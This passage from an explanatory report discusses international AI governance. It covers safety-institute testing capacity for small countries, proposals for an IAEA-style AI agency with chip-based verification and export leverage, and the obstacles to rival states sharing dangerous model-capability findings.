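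Most small countries would probably do best with a team that can question other people's tests and add a few of its own. The team could repeat a sample of another institute's tasks, test the model in local languages and advise ministers on warnings from abroad. Five specialists at UK AISI's top rate would cost about £830,000 a year including pensions, and less where salaries are lower. Qiao and colleagues recommend that countries compare methods and run joint tests before they consider formally accepting each other's results.

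### Proposals for an international agency

The network has no power to inspect a company or require a member to share anything. In 2023 the UN secretary-general, the Pope and others proposed a stronger body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sets nuclear safeguards, inspects facilities and promotes peaceful uses of nuclear technology.

Belfield described how such an agency might grow from the network and the AI summits. The institutes would first test new models and share what they learned. Governments would turn the best methods into common standards, then let the agency check whether companies and countries followed them, and eventually try data centre inspections. The agency would also help poorer countries get access to AI and its benefits, which would give them a reason to join.

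Inspectors might be able to do some of the monitoring without seeing any secrets. In one proposal Belfield describes, an auditor sends mathematical challenges to randomly chosen chips in a data centre. If a chip responds late, it may be busy with an unreported training run. The auditor learns only whether the chip is in use.

Critics object that software is much harder to control than uranium. Belfield replies that training a frontier model requires enormous amounts of electricity and chips from very few suppliers. He suggests backing the agency with an agreement to sell advanced chips only to countries that follow its rules. This would give the agency leverage as long as leading models need those chips in large, visible clusters. He accepts that the case would weaken if developers found more efficient methods or could spread training across many sites. A country that can make its own advanced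 chips would also have less to lose by staying out.

Critics also doubted that governments agreed enough about the risks. Belfield expected the institutes' tests to provide the missing evidence. By late 2026 there was much more evidence, but the network's published joint work still covered methods rather than dangerous findings about unreleased models.

The most serious obstacle is that rival states are unlikely to share such findings. Tests of how well a model attacks computer networks can warn friendly governments, but they are also useful to hostile ones because they may reveal what the developer has achieved and which defences do not work. In June 2026 the American government kept even its allies' citizens from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It would have been very unlikely to send details of what those models could do to an agency with Chinese or Russian staff.

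In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found a separate institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Its aims include safe and fair AI development, which overlaps with the purposes of the network that China has not joined. A country without a frontier developer could take part in both, but it might receive conflicting assessments and lack the staff to judge between them.

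Supporters can answer that the IAEA began in 1957, during the Cold War, and that inspectors can confirm compliance without revealing everything they saw. Rivals also share an interest in preventing terrorists from making biological weapons. They could start with models whose weights are already public, because a rival can download and test them anyway. CAISI published its findings on the Chinese model GLM-5.2, so officials in Beijing could read them. An agreement limited to models with public weights would have covered the March model from May onwards, but a warning would have been most useful in April.
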